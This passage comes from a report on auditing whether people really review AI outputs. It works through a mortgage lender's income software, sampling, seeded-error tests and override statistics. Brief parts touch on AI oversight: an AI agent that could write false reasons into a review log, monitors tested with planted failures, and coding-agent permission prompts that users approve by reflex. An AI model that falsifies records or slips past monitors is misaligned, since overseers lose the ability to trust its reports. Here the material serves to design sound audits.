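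Adverse selection depends on how easily weak applicants can pass, so it is avoidable. If the assessment actually tests reviewers, a lender whose underwriters miss most errors has to improve their performance or fail. But strict assessment costs money. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail, built up a backlog, and had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman examined it. It later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

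If the law required a certificate, good and bad companies alike would have to apply, so applicants would no longer be self-selected. The requirement would also create demand for the cheapest audit that satisfies the law. Brundage and colleagues see this risk in any threshold that triggers compulsory audits, since auditors may respond by producing many poor ones.

### The allegations against Delve

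In 2026 an anonymous author on Substack accused Delve, a start-up that sold AI-powered security and privacy compliance services, of fraud. According to Inc., the author claimed that Delve had generated identical audit reports, fabricated evidence of security controls and outsourced certifications to unaccredited firms abroad. Delve disputed the claims and said the reports were similar because they used standard industry templates. Several clients said they were moving to competitors, but this does not show that the accusations are true.

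Delve's explanation is plausible up to a point, because honest auditors also use templates. Similar wording therefore proves little, and a buyer should look for details that a template cannot supply. In a report on the lender's oversight, these would include when the auditor tested the software, how the auditor selected loan files, and which exceptions the auditor found. If two clients' reports contain the same exceptions, a shared template is unlikely to explain the match.

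### The competence an oversight auditor needs

An honest auditor can still miss a problem if they lack the right knowledge. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of leading AI developers to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with other specialists added where needed. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. He notes that neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system.

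For human oversight, the team also needs a specialist in human factors, the study of how equipment and working conditions affect people's performance. Suppose the lender's underwriters approve income figures after 20 seconds on average. A security auditor can establish that nobody has tampered with the time stamps. An experienced underwriter knows that checking a self-employed applicant's tax returns takes several minutes. A human-factors specialist would investigate why the underwriters hurry, and might find that the screen shows the software's figure before the payslips, or that approvals speed up towards the end of a shift.

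Few people have all these skills. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a lead auditor bring in specialists as subcontractors while remaining responsible for the whole audit, including its scope and conclusions. A buyer can ask for the team members' names and qualifications, and ask which of them have worked in human factors or in the client's industry.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. These requirements add to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 is therefore relevant to a certificate like Mortgage Magic's, but not to a product seal or a test of reviewers.

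### What the auditor may see

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. They designed the levels for developers of the most capable AI systems, and their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, apply to those companies. An audit of one lender's review process would be a much smaller job.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Main basis for the conclusions | What can remain hidden |
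|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's own statements, plus limited tests | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Evidence that the auditor gathers directly | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Access to all relevant records, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring |
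| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independently selected teams, short-notice inspections and tamper-evident records | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The first level is the highest reached in current practice for these developers, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call it an audit. They consider the third level very difficult today and the fourth infeasible. For human oversight, the step from the first level to the second matters most, because a first-level auditor can't detect differences between documentation and actual practice. A first-level result can therefore support the claim that a company provides for oversight, but not that its staff carry it out.

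The paper also classifies technical access by how much of the model an auditor can see. With "black-box" access, the auditor sends inputs and studies the outputs. "White-box" access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internal workings. An oversight auditor often has more need of what the paper calls "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, logs and other material from the organisation. For example, full access to the income software's internals would not reveal that the lender had switched off the approval step.

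At the lender, each further kind of access would reveal something different:

- **Documents** contain the rule that a second underwriter checks self-employed borrowers.
- **A demonstration** by the vendor shows that the software can enforce this rule, at least with the vendor's settings.
- **The live system** shows whether the lender has enabled the rule.
- **Interviews** may reveal that the second underwriter usually signs without opening the file, because the manager expects 90 files a day.
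- **Observation** shows how the work is done, although people who know that someone is watching may take more care than usual.

The auditor should choose which underwriters to interview and talk to them alone, because a manager could select the most careful ones, and underwriters may not speak freely with their manager in the room. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. A report that only lists the missing material under "limitations" lets the client benefit from hiding it.

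Companies have legitimate reasons for restricting access. Payslips and tax returns contain personal data, and the vendor may worry about exposing its trade secrets. The paper's solutions include work on the client's premises, monitored devices and confidentiality agreements with penalties. Any of these would let an auditor read the lender's loan files without taking copies away.

Even an auditor with good access sees only the period under audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and settings, and that it lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes. An oversight certificate should also list the number of reviewers and their daily workload. If the lender halved its review team, it would then have to report the change instead of relying on the certificate until the next annual audit.

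### Attempts to build a profession

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects financial audits and disciplines the firms that perform them. Congress created the board after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar body for AI and an accreditation programme for auditors. The paper estimates that the specialised organisations that assess the safety of leading AI models employ only a few hundred people. Several of these organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. The forum's first standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on results.

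The British government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance in September 2025. It planned to bring together experts and organisations to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on the information that auditors need. In the United States, supporters of "independent verification organisations" want states to license private bodies to assess AI developers. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a version of this that would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would make certificates more valuable even to careless developers, so the state would have to check the assessors' work and withdraw licences from lenient ones.

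The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump, as did OpenAI's president and Elon Musk, for SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reported that the controls include giving oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems. The announcement included no enforcement mechanism.

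In December the companies agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that they will hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

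Desai had already criticised the accord for not defining who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Without these definitions, two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The companies also have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, so they may hire auditors and agree on fees and access a month before anyone has settled what the auditors will check.

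## Auditing whether human review takes place as described

Even with good access, an auditor needs a method for checking whether people really review an AI system's outputs. Financial auditors have one because companies often rely on management review controls, in which a manager looks over the accounts to catch mistakes. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, covers these controls in two documents. *AS 2201* is the binding standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting. *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2013), also known as Staff Audit Practice Alert 11, explains how to apply the standard but adds no rules.

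According to the alert, checking that someone signed off on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective. An underwriter's click on "accept" in the income software is the same kind of evidence.

Even experienced auditors can test controls badly. PCAOB inspectors examined 309 audits by eight US firms and found that in 46 of them (15 per cent) the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion on the client's controls. PCAOB's *Observations From 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012) lists weak testing of management reviews among the most pervasive problems. In 39 of the 46 audits, the firm also lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion on the accounts themselves. Auditors who trust a control check the figures behind it less, and a lender that trusts an oversight certificate may also do less checking of its own.

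### Defining the control and testing its design

The audit starts with a description of the control that is specific enough for an auditor to find it false. "Underwriters review income figures" is too vague. A better description for the mortgage lender would be "Before each loan decision, an underwriter works out the applicant's income from the payslips or tax returns, compares it with the software's figure, and corrects any difference of more than 5 per cent."

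The auditor then follows one case through the whole process, using the same documents and software as the staff and questioning them at the important points. AS 2201 calls this a walkthrough. At the lender, it might show that the software sends its figure to the pricing team before an underwriter has opened the file.

The auditor next tests the control's design by considering whether it would catch serious errors if competent people with the necessary authority carried it out as prescribed. For a review, this depends largely on what PCAOB calls precision, meaning how small an error the review can detect. The table applies the factors in PCAOB's alert to the lender.

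| Factor | Question about the underwriter's review | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Does the underwriter look for wrong figures? | The underwriter only has to comment on the software's warnings |
| Level of detail | Does the underwriter check each figure? | A manager checks the monthly average, in which high and low errors cancel out |
| Consistency and frequency | Does the review take place on every file, before the loan decision? | Underwriters catch up at the end of the month |
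| Connection to the risk | Does the check concern the income itself? | The underwriter checks only that the payslip belongs to the applicant |
| Expectations | What does the underwriter compare the figure with? | The software's own explanation |
| Threshold for investigation | How large a difference does the underwriter look into? | 20 per cent, although 5 per cent can change the loan decision |
| Investigation and correction | What happens when the underwriter finds a difference? | The underwriter reports it, but the loan goes ahead with the old figure |
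| Person | Does the reviewer have the competence and authority to change the figure? | A trainee needs a manager's consent |
| Information | Are the data on the screen complete and accurate? | The screen shows the software's extract instead of the payslip |

The threshold alone can make a careful review useless. Suppose the software reports a monthly income of $7,000 for an applicant who earns $6,000, an error of about 17 per cent. Underwriters who investigate only differences above 20 per cent would let it pass while following the procedure correctly.

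The quality of the information reviewers rely on is a bigger problem for AI review than for accounts. In PCAOB's worked example, branch controllers compare each branch's expenses with last year's expenses and with a forecast. An underwriter may have no separate figure to check against if the software supplies both the income figure and the extract meant to support it. If the software misreads a payslip, the two will agree but both will be wrong. PCAOB expects auditors to test the data behind a review as well as the review itself, so at the lender the auditor should compare some of the extracts on the screen with the original documents.

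### Drawing a sample over a period

Once the design looks sound, the auditor tests whether people carry out the control. The auditor should draw the sample for this operating test from a list of every figure the software proposed, because a sample from the review log could never include a file that skipped review. Suppose the lender decided 12,000 loans with the software in a year and the log contains 11,400 reviews. The auditor can report the 600 files missing from the log, 5 per cent of the total, as a finding before opening any of them.

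AS 2201 treats tests over a longer period as stronger evidence than tests over a shorter one. A good sample for the lender would therefore cover quiet weeks, busy month-ends, and every underwriter and office. PCAOB's inspectors criticised firms that tested some of a client's locations and applied the results to the rest without checking that they all worked the same way. PCAOB also wants auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that a client cannot prepare for them. The number of files to test depends on how rare the failures are and how certain the auditor wants to be.

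Auditors often do this work months before the date of their opinion and must then update the results. The inspectors found that some firms had tested highly subjective controls three to six months early and then asked only general questions about whether anything had changed. This shortcut is even riskier for AI review, because a vendor can replace the model overnight. If the lender's software received a major update in October, tests from June are weak evidence of how underwriters handle the new version's errors.

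### Inspecting, watching and repeating reviews

AS 2201 ranks four types of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking people, observing them, inspecting documents, and repeating the control, which auditors call re-performance. Asking people is never sufficient on its own.

In each sampled file, the auditor looks for the steps the underwriter took and the conclusion that followed. If an underwriter reduced an income from $5,200 to $4,800, the auditor can check the calculation and confirm that the loan decision used the lower figure. Accepted figures are harder to check because the underwriter leaves little record beyond the click. The auditor may at least be able to tell from the document system whether the underwriter opened the payslips before accepting the figure.

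I would rank observation higher for AI review than PCAOB does for financial controls in general. An auditor sitting beside an underwriter can see whether the underwriter works out the income independently or just glances at the software's figure, which documents may not show. People may take more care when watched, so a bad performance under observation is much stronger evidence than a good one.

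An experienced underwriter on the audit team repeats a review by working out the income from the original documents, without seeing the software's figure or the first underwriter's decision. The team then compares all three. In the PCAOB's example, the auditor similarly redoes a branch controller's analysis and compares the results, then reads summaries of the controllers' meetings with the chief financial officer about the differences.

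Even this test is limited when errors are rare. If 2 per cent of the software's figures are wrong, a random sample of 50 files contains one wrong figure on average, and there is a 36 per cent chance that it contains none (0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36). The auditor may then find that every final figure was right without learning whether the underwriters would have noticed a wrong one. PCAOB warns auditors that the absence of errors in the accounts does not prove that a control works. A lender might have had no complaints about its income figures because the software made few errors that month.

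Guidance written for AI audits can be much less demanding. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) sets out six steps for auditing human supervision. The auditor verifies that the customer has defined processes for it, examines whether they comply with regulations and are based on risk, confirms that the responsible people have implemented them, and inspects whether the customer monitors them with metrics and updates them. An auditor could sample and repeat reviews when confirming implementation, but none of the six steps mentions either. The guidelines do tell auditors to select samples for other controls, such as transfers of personal data and exceptions to company policy.

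### Reporting exceptions

Suppose the auditor examines 60 of the lender's files. In 52, the underwriter reviewed the figure as described. In five, the underwriter accepted the figure without opening any document, and in three, the review took place after the loan decision. The report should give these numbers and describe both kinds of failure, because they have different causes. The underwriter might have been rushed in the first five cases, while in the other three the software apparently did not hold the decision until the review was done.

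AS 2201 accepts that a control can be effective despite an occasional deviation. The auditor must therefore decide how many deviations are too many, ideally before drawing the sample, so that the decision is made before a client unhappy with the results can dispute it. The severity of a weakness depends on whether the control could fail to catch an error and how large that error could be, not on whether the control has already missed one. The lender therefore could not dismiss the eight exceptions by showing that all eight figures were right.

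The lender may also have a quality team that checks loans later. PCAOB accepts such a "compensating" control only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a serious error. Rechecking 2 per cent of loans after the money has gone out would not qualify.

The auditor may also want to rely on tests by the lender's own staff. The PCAOB permits this if those staff are competent and objective, but advises little or no reliance on their tests where a control requires a lot of judgement. If the client restricts the auditor's work, the auditor cannot give an opinion and must say so or withdraw.

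### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two audits of the same review process can end in conclusions of different strength. The usual terms for these differences come from IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information.

In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives an opinion, such as "the underwriters reviewed the income figures as described". In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work, accepts a greater risk, and states the conclusion in a negative form, such as "nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that the underwriters did not review the figures as described". Limited assurance still has to be meaningful, which the IAASB defines as raising the reader's confidence to a degree "clearly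 more than inconsequential". An auditor who only read the lender's procedures would find it hard to justify even the negative conclusion, because the procedures could not reveal a missed review.

The level of assurance describes how sure the auditor is, but a buyer also needs to know which claim the assurance covers. Limited assurance that underwriters compared each figure with the payslips is more useful to the lender than reasonable assurance that the software has an override button.

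### Reports on a date and reports on a period

SOC 2 reports, which accountants issue on a service provider's controls, come in two types. Type 1 evaluates how well an organisation has designed and implemented its controls at one point in time, as TechTarget's *SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2)* explains. Type 2 also covers whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period. *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, by the audit firm Wolf & Company, says this period is commonly 12 months but can range from six to 18. It advises anyone who receives a Type 1 report to ask why the provider chose that type and whether a Type 2 report will follow.

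Suppose the lender has the mandatory approval step switched on when a Type 1 auditor visits on 30 June, then switches it off the next day to clear a backlog. The Type 1 report remains correct because it describes only 30 June. An auditor who samples files from July to December for a Type 2 report has a good chance of finding loans that nobody reviewed.

A Type 2 report can still miss human oversight if the provider leaves it out of the scope. ANS (2025), a managed-services company, has published a Type 2 report for the year from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025. Its title limits the examination to controls "relevant to security". A comparison table from the US Department of Labor (2022) lists the other possible subjects as availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A check on AI outputs would probably fit best under processing integrity. The report also contains management's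 description of the system, which is where a buyer should first look for the review control. If the control is not described there, the auditor had no reason to test it. A buyer should make the same check with the product that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, in which human review is optional.

### The Information Commissioner's toolkit

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data-protection regulator, has an audit toolkit that covers human review of AI. Its *Human review* addresses decisions that significantly affect people, who may have a right not to be subject to purely automated ones. If a reviewer merely confirms what the system proposes, the organisation may be breaking the law while believing that a human decides. The ICO attributes such reviews to automation bias and to outputs that people cannot interpret.

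The ICO expects an organisation to document a test plan that sets out the criteria, sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance (how far results may fall short of the target). It also expects the organisation to log each case in which a reviewer overrode the AI, with the reasons, and to report test results to senior management. Reviewers need suitable qualifications, training, a manageable caseload, independence and enough standing to influence senior decisions. If another company supplies the reviewers, the ICO expects the organisation to check that they do the work at the right stage and as directed.

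The ICO gives no numbers for any of this, so an auditor has to judge whether the organisation's own are sensible. Caseload is the easiest, because it needs only arithmetic. Suppose that each underwriter at the lender handles 90 files in a working day of 7.5 hours, which allows five minutes per file. A third of the applicants are self-employed, and checking their tax returns takes 12 minutes. The other files take four minutes each. The day's work then requires

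30 × 12 + 60 × 4 = 600 minutes,

or ten hours. The underwriters cannot be reviewing every file as described, and the auditor has established this without opening one.

The tolerances are of limited help in auditing human review because the ICO applies them to errors in the AI's outputs. If the lender sets a target accuracy of 97 per cent and the software gets 98 per cent of its figures right, the lender meets the target even if its underwriters never correct anything. An auditor of oversight would want a second pair of targets for the errors reviewers catch and the correct outputs they change.

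The toolkit also recognises that reviewers can make things worse. The ICO wants organisations to log what reviewers considered when making a decision, and to have a way to review decisions again or overturn them, for example because of "one rogue human reviewer". It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to find out whether a reviewer's input is meaningful. This comes closest to testing whether reviewers notice errors, but the ICO lists it as an option to consider, not as a way to meet its expectations.

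### What a useful record contains

Most of these tests depend on records, but many review logs contain only a name, a date and a decision. The table shows what an auditor could do with a fuller record of every review, including reviews where the reviewer accepted the output.

| Record | Content at the lender | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Output shown | The exact figure and any warning, with the software version | Repeating the review under the same conditions |
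| Information available | The documents on the screen, and which ones the underwriter opened | Deciding whether the underwriter could have noticed an error |
| Time spent | When the underwriter opened the file, was active in it and decided | Finding reviews too short to be real |
| Decision | Accepted, changed or referred to a colleague, with the final figure | Confirming that the loan decision used that figure |
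| Reason | A short explanation in the underwriter's words | Telling a considered judgement from a habit |
| Later outcome | The correct income, if a later check or complaint establishes it | Counting caught and missed errors |

The last row is the hardest to fill and the most valuable. The lender may learn the correct income only if it audits the loan, the borrower defaults or an applicant complains. Applicants rejected because a figure understated their income may never find out, so the errors that surface in ordinary business are a biased sample.

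Such detailed records also let the lender monitor underwriters at work. The lender should therefore restrict who can see the records and how long it keeps them. Underwriters may also change how they work if they fear that a manager will time them.

A European draft standard of May 2026, prEN 18229-1, covers logging. Like the companion draft on human oversight, it mainly addresses organisations that place AI systems on the market, which in the lender's case is the vendor. Its table of contents groups the events to log by whether they help analyse hazardous situations, reveal possible substantial modifications, or support monitoring by the provider or deployer after the sale. Storage, retention, log protection and privacy also have headings, but these all fall on a single page.

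In the draft, only the part on remote biometric identification has a separate heading for the people involved in review. An underwriter's decision might count as an event that helps the lender monitor the software, but a vendor could also log only what the software did and leave the lender to record the human review. A buyer should settle in the contract who records the review. The draft went out for comment, and its text can still change.

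### Records that the AI system cannot alter

The log is poor evidence if the system under review writes it, because the entries may not reflect what the underwriters did. A programming error might cause the income software to mark every file as "reviewed" when it exports the data. An AI agent with permission to edit loan files could fill in a missing reason with convincing prose.

Independent systems are a better source. The login service can show whether the underwriter was at work, the document store can show which payslips they opened, and the loan system can show when the final figure arrived. The AI software, the underwriters and their manager should not have permission to change any of these records. If the review log contains an approval at 14:05 by someone who logged out at noon, the auditor has found either a shared password or a false entry.

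The PCAOB has dealt with a similar weakness in financial audits. Some firms tested a manager's review but not the computer system that produced the manager's report, or the query that selected its data. A faulty query could leave out the very files where the review failed. The auditor of an AI review should therefore obtain the full data and write the query, or at least check the client's query line by line.

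Original documents need protection too. PCAOB has added a requirement that auditors evaluate the reliability of external information that a company gives them in electronic form. According to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), it applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Payslips would be comparable information for the lender. If the income software cleans up a scanned payslip and overwrites the original, an auditor who repeats the review will repeat any mistake the software made. The lender can prevent this by storing the original when it arrives, together with a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

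### What an override rate can show

Companies often summarise a review log by its override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change. As in the earlier invented month, this rate does not show how many errors the reviewers caught, and it also does not show whether they added any. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 income figures, 20 of them wrong, and the underwriters change 20. The table assumes that when they change a wrong figure they correct it, and when they change a correct figure they make it wrong.

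| Wrong figures changed | Correct figures changed | Detection rate | False-override rate | Wrong figures after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 1.0% | 20 |
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 2.0% | 40 |

The override rate is 2 per cent in every row, which might look ideal because it matches the software's error rate. In the second row, the lender pays for 1,000 reviews and ends up with as many wrong figures as it would have without them. In the third, the reviews double the number of errors.

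The override rate becomes more informative if the auditor has an independent estimate of the software's errors, for example from repeated reviews. Underwriters cannot catch more errors than the number of figures they change, so

detection rate ≤ overrides / errors.

If reviewers changed only 5 figures and 20 were wrong, they caught at most 25 per cent of the errors. A very low override rate can therefore prove that oversight is failing, but a higher rate is not proof that it works.

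### Approval rates: the case of coding agents

Where reviewers can only approve or reject, the approval rate is 100 per cent minus the rejection rate. Coding agents are a large real-world example, because they often ask a programmer for permission before they run a command. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests, and it believes that many users click by reflex. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

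The rate alone does not establish that. Users reject 30 of every 1,000 requests, which could be all the dangerous ones if there were exactly 30, but at most 30 per cent of them if there were 100. Anthropic also found that users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, and takes this as a sign of closer scrutiny. That seems plausible, but a programmer can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39 per cent is not a detection rate either.

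Anthropic had to run an experiment to find out what users miss. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was making the case for an automatic check to replace such approvals. But the result shows that an approval log should give an auditor little assurance, because the 910 mistaken approvals would look like any others in it.

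An approval rate also leaves out anything that never reaches a reviewer. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. At the lender, the equivalent would be files that the software processed while the approval step was off. The auditor should ask for the number of outputs that took effect without review and report it next to the approval rate.

### Review time

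Average review time has the same weakness as the override rate. Suppose the underwriters in the first and third rows of the table all spend three minutes on each file. Those in the first row compare the figure with the payslips and catch all 20 errors. Those in the third row spend the time reading the software's extract, which repeats each mistake, and catch none.

Averages also don't show how people distribute their time. An underwriter who spends 10 seconds on each of 80 files and 20 minutes on each of another 10 has the same average, 2 minutes and 22 seconds, as a colleague who spends that long on every file. The auditor needs the individual times, and needs them separated by type of case because 15 seconds may be enough to compare one payslip with one figure.

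Very short review times are the most useful because they can rule out a proper review, since nobody can read two tax returns in four seconds. But if the lender responds by setting a minimum time, underwriters can leave the file open while they answer e-mail, and the auditor can no longer identify inadequate reviews by their short times.

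## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A review log cannot show how many wrong outputs passed unnoticed, so somebody has to test the reviewers. The most thorough option that Langer and colleagues describe is an experiment in which reviewers monitor an AI system for a set period while researchers record whether the reviewers detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. This needs specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and firm conclusions may take several studies. Langer and colleagues therefore describe finding a middle ground between checklists and experiments as a task for the near future. One option they suggest is to add an experiment where a checklist gives an unclear result.

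That option would miss the most misleading cases. A lender with a working override and trained underwriters gets a clear result from a checklist, even if the underwriters accept every figure. It would be safer to decide who has to be tested based on the risk of the AI system.

Seeded cases with known right answers, as in the repaired lending scheme, are a promising middle ground. Reviewers handle them as part of their ordinary work, so the test doesn't require a laboratory. The ICO's "mystery shopping" is one version of this method. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, point out that US regulators already require similar tests in other fields. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples or face sanctions, and airport screeners see fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens.

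Such tests are still rare for people who oversee AI. One public example is Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers rejected 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. Apollo Research has planted failures to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, report that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the employees who review what those monitors flag.

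### A protocol for seeded cases

The tester chooses the errors from the risk assessment, which lists the ways a wrong output can cause harm. For the income software, the errors might include a misread payslip, a bonus counted twice, income before tax in place of income after tax, and a missing second job. Some errors should make the income too low, because those harm applicants and are rarely noticed unless someone looks for them.

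A reviewer's score can depend considerably on which errors the tester plants. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) planted wrong figures in short financial briefs and had an AI model check them against company filings. When a brief contained another company's figure, which also left a visible duplicate, the model caught the error 89 per cent of the time. It caught the other kinds of error, such as transposed digits or a figure from an earlier period, 44 to 67 per cent of the time. Underwriters may find different errors easy to catch, but a tester could still raise the underwriters' scores by planting only conspicuous ones.

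Testers should also include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. People seem to find omissions hard to spot too. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, explains that a clinician has to recognise what is absent to spot an omission. If the income software drops a second job and its payslip, the income figure will still match every document on the underwriter's screen.

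An oversight tester could use the design of the study reported in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026). The study used one clean copy of each scientific paper and three copies with errors. It included four types of error at three levels of severity, and spread the 12 combinations over the three copies so that none contained an unrealistic number of errors. The clean copy shows how often a reviewer objects to something that is correct. At the lender, the levels might be an income that is wrong by 6, 15 or 40 per cent. The tester should report results separately for each type and level, because an average could hide a kind of error that nobody catches.

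Next, the tester establishes the correct income for each case. Two experienced underwriters work it out from the original documents, without seeing the software's figure or each other's result. If they disagree by more than the lender's tolerance, the tester settles the difference or drops the case. The tester also defines what counts as catching an error. Lijo counted an error as caught only if the reviewer corrected it to the true value. For oversight, the loan decision must also use the corrected value. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking whether reviewers were able to alter outcomes. If an underwriter corrects a figure and the software restores the old one, the report should record both that the underwriter did well and that the lender's oversight failed.

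The underwriters and the managers who distribute the work must not know which cases are seeded. If the lender's software sends only low-confidence figures to an underwriter, the tester should insert the errors before that selection, because Pistillo and colleagues want to measure the share of planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Cases placed directly in the underwriters' queue would test only the underwriters and would not reveal the errors that the software never shows them.

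Seeded errors should be about as rare as real ones. Lijo refers to the low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss more targets in a search when targets are rare. His own experiment shows how expectations can affect an AI reviewer. In one part, 30 per cent of the briefs contained an error. When the AI knew this, no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3 per cent, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs still contained a wrong figure at the end. An underwriter who finds an error in every third file may likewise become more careful than usual.

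Suppose 12 underwriters each handle 50 files a day and about 2 per cent of the software's figures are wrong. If the tester seeds an error in one file in 200, the underwriters together see three seeded errors a day, and the overall error rate rises only to about 2.5 per cent. A test with 61 seeded errors then takes about 20 working days.

The test must not harm applicants. The safest seeded cases use an invented applicant or a copy of a closed file with the personal details changed. If the tester alters a figure in a live application, the system must hold the file after the underwriter's decision until someone restores the correct figure. Afterwards, the lender removes the seeded files from its loan statistics and from any data it uses to improve the software.

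Underwriters also need some protection. The lender should tell them that it runs such tests, but not when, and explain how it will use individual results. An underwriter who can lose a bonus over one missed error has a reason to change every doubtful figure, including correct ones.

The tester writes down the pass marks, the grounds for excluding a case and the method of analysis before the first case goes in. Langer and colleagues warn that organisations can justify almost any oversight arrangement in hindsight as the best one possible. After scoring, the tester should discuss some missed cases with the underwriters, since *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with qualitative case reviews. An underwriter may explain, for example, that the payslip took 40 seconds to load, which correction rates would not show.

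Test results also go out of date. Langer and colleagues ask whether testers should repeat a test after every software update or change of staff, but do not answer. For the lender, a sensible rule would be to repeat the test after a new model version, a redesigned screen or a large increase in workload, and otherwise once a year.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test, recommends measuring the catch rate on seeded faults over time and periodically measuring how well reviewers do without the machine's help. The lender could give some of its underwriters the same loan files without the software's figure. If underwriters work out the right income unaided but accept the wrong figure when the software proposes it, they have the necessary skill, and automation bias becomes a likely explanation. This comparison would also help with the problem Laux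 and Ruschemeier raise, that a single accepted error rarely proves bias.

### Detection, false overrides and the reviewer's threshold

The test produces the detection rate, *H*, and the false-override rate, *F*:

*H* = wrong outputs caught / all wrong outputs

*F* = correct outputs overridden / all correct outputs

A test needs to measure both how often reviewers catch errors and how often they reject correct figures, because reviewers could catch every error by rejecting everything. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes testing people on only one kind of case as a surprisingly common mistake in research. Overall accuracy is no substitute for the two rates, because if 2 per cent of the software's figures are wrong, an underwriter who accepts every figure is right 98 per cent of the time but catches no errors.

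*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well a person distinguishes two kinds of case and how readily they raise the alarm. In this model, every file raises some degree of suspicion in the underwriter, who intervenes when that suspicion exceeds their personal threshold. Wrong figures look more suspicious on average, but a correct figure can look odd and a wrong one can look plausible.

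Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas for both qualities:

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Spreadsheets have a function for it.

Suppose that the underwriters catch 80 per cent of the wrong figures and override 10 per cent of the correct ones. Then z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so

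*d*′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12

*c* = −½ (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22.

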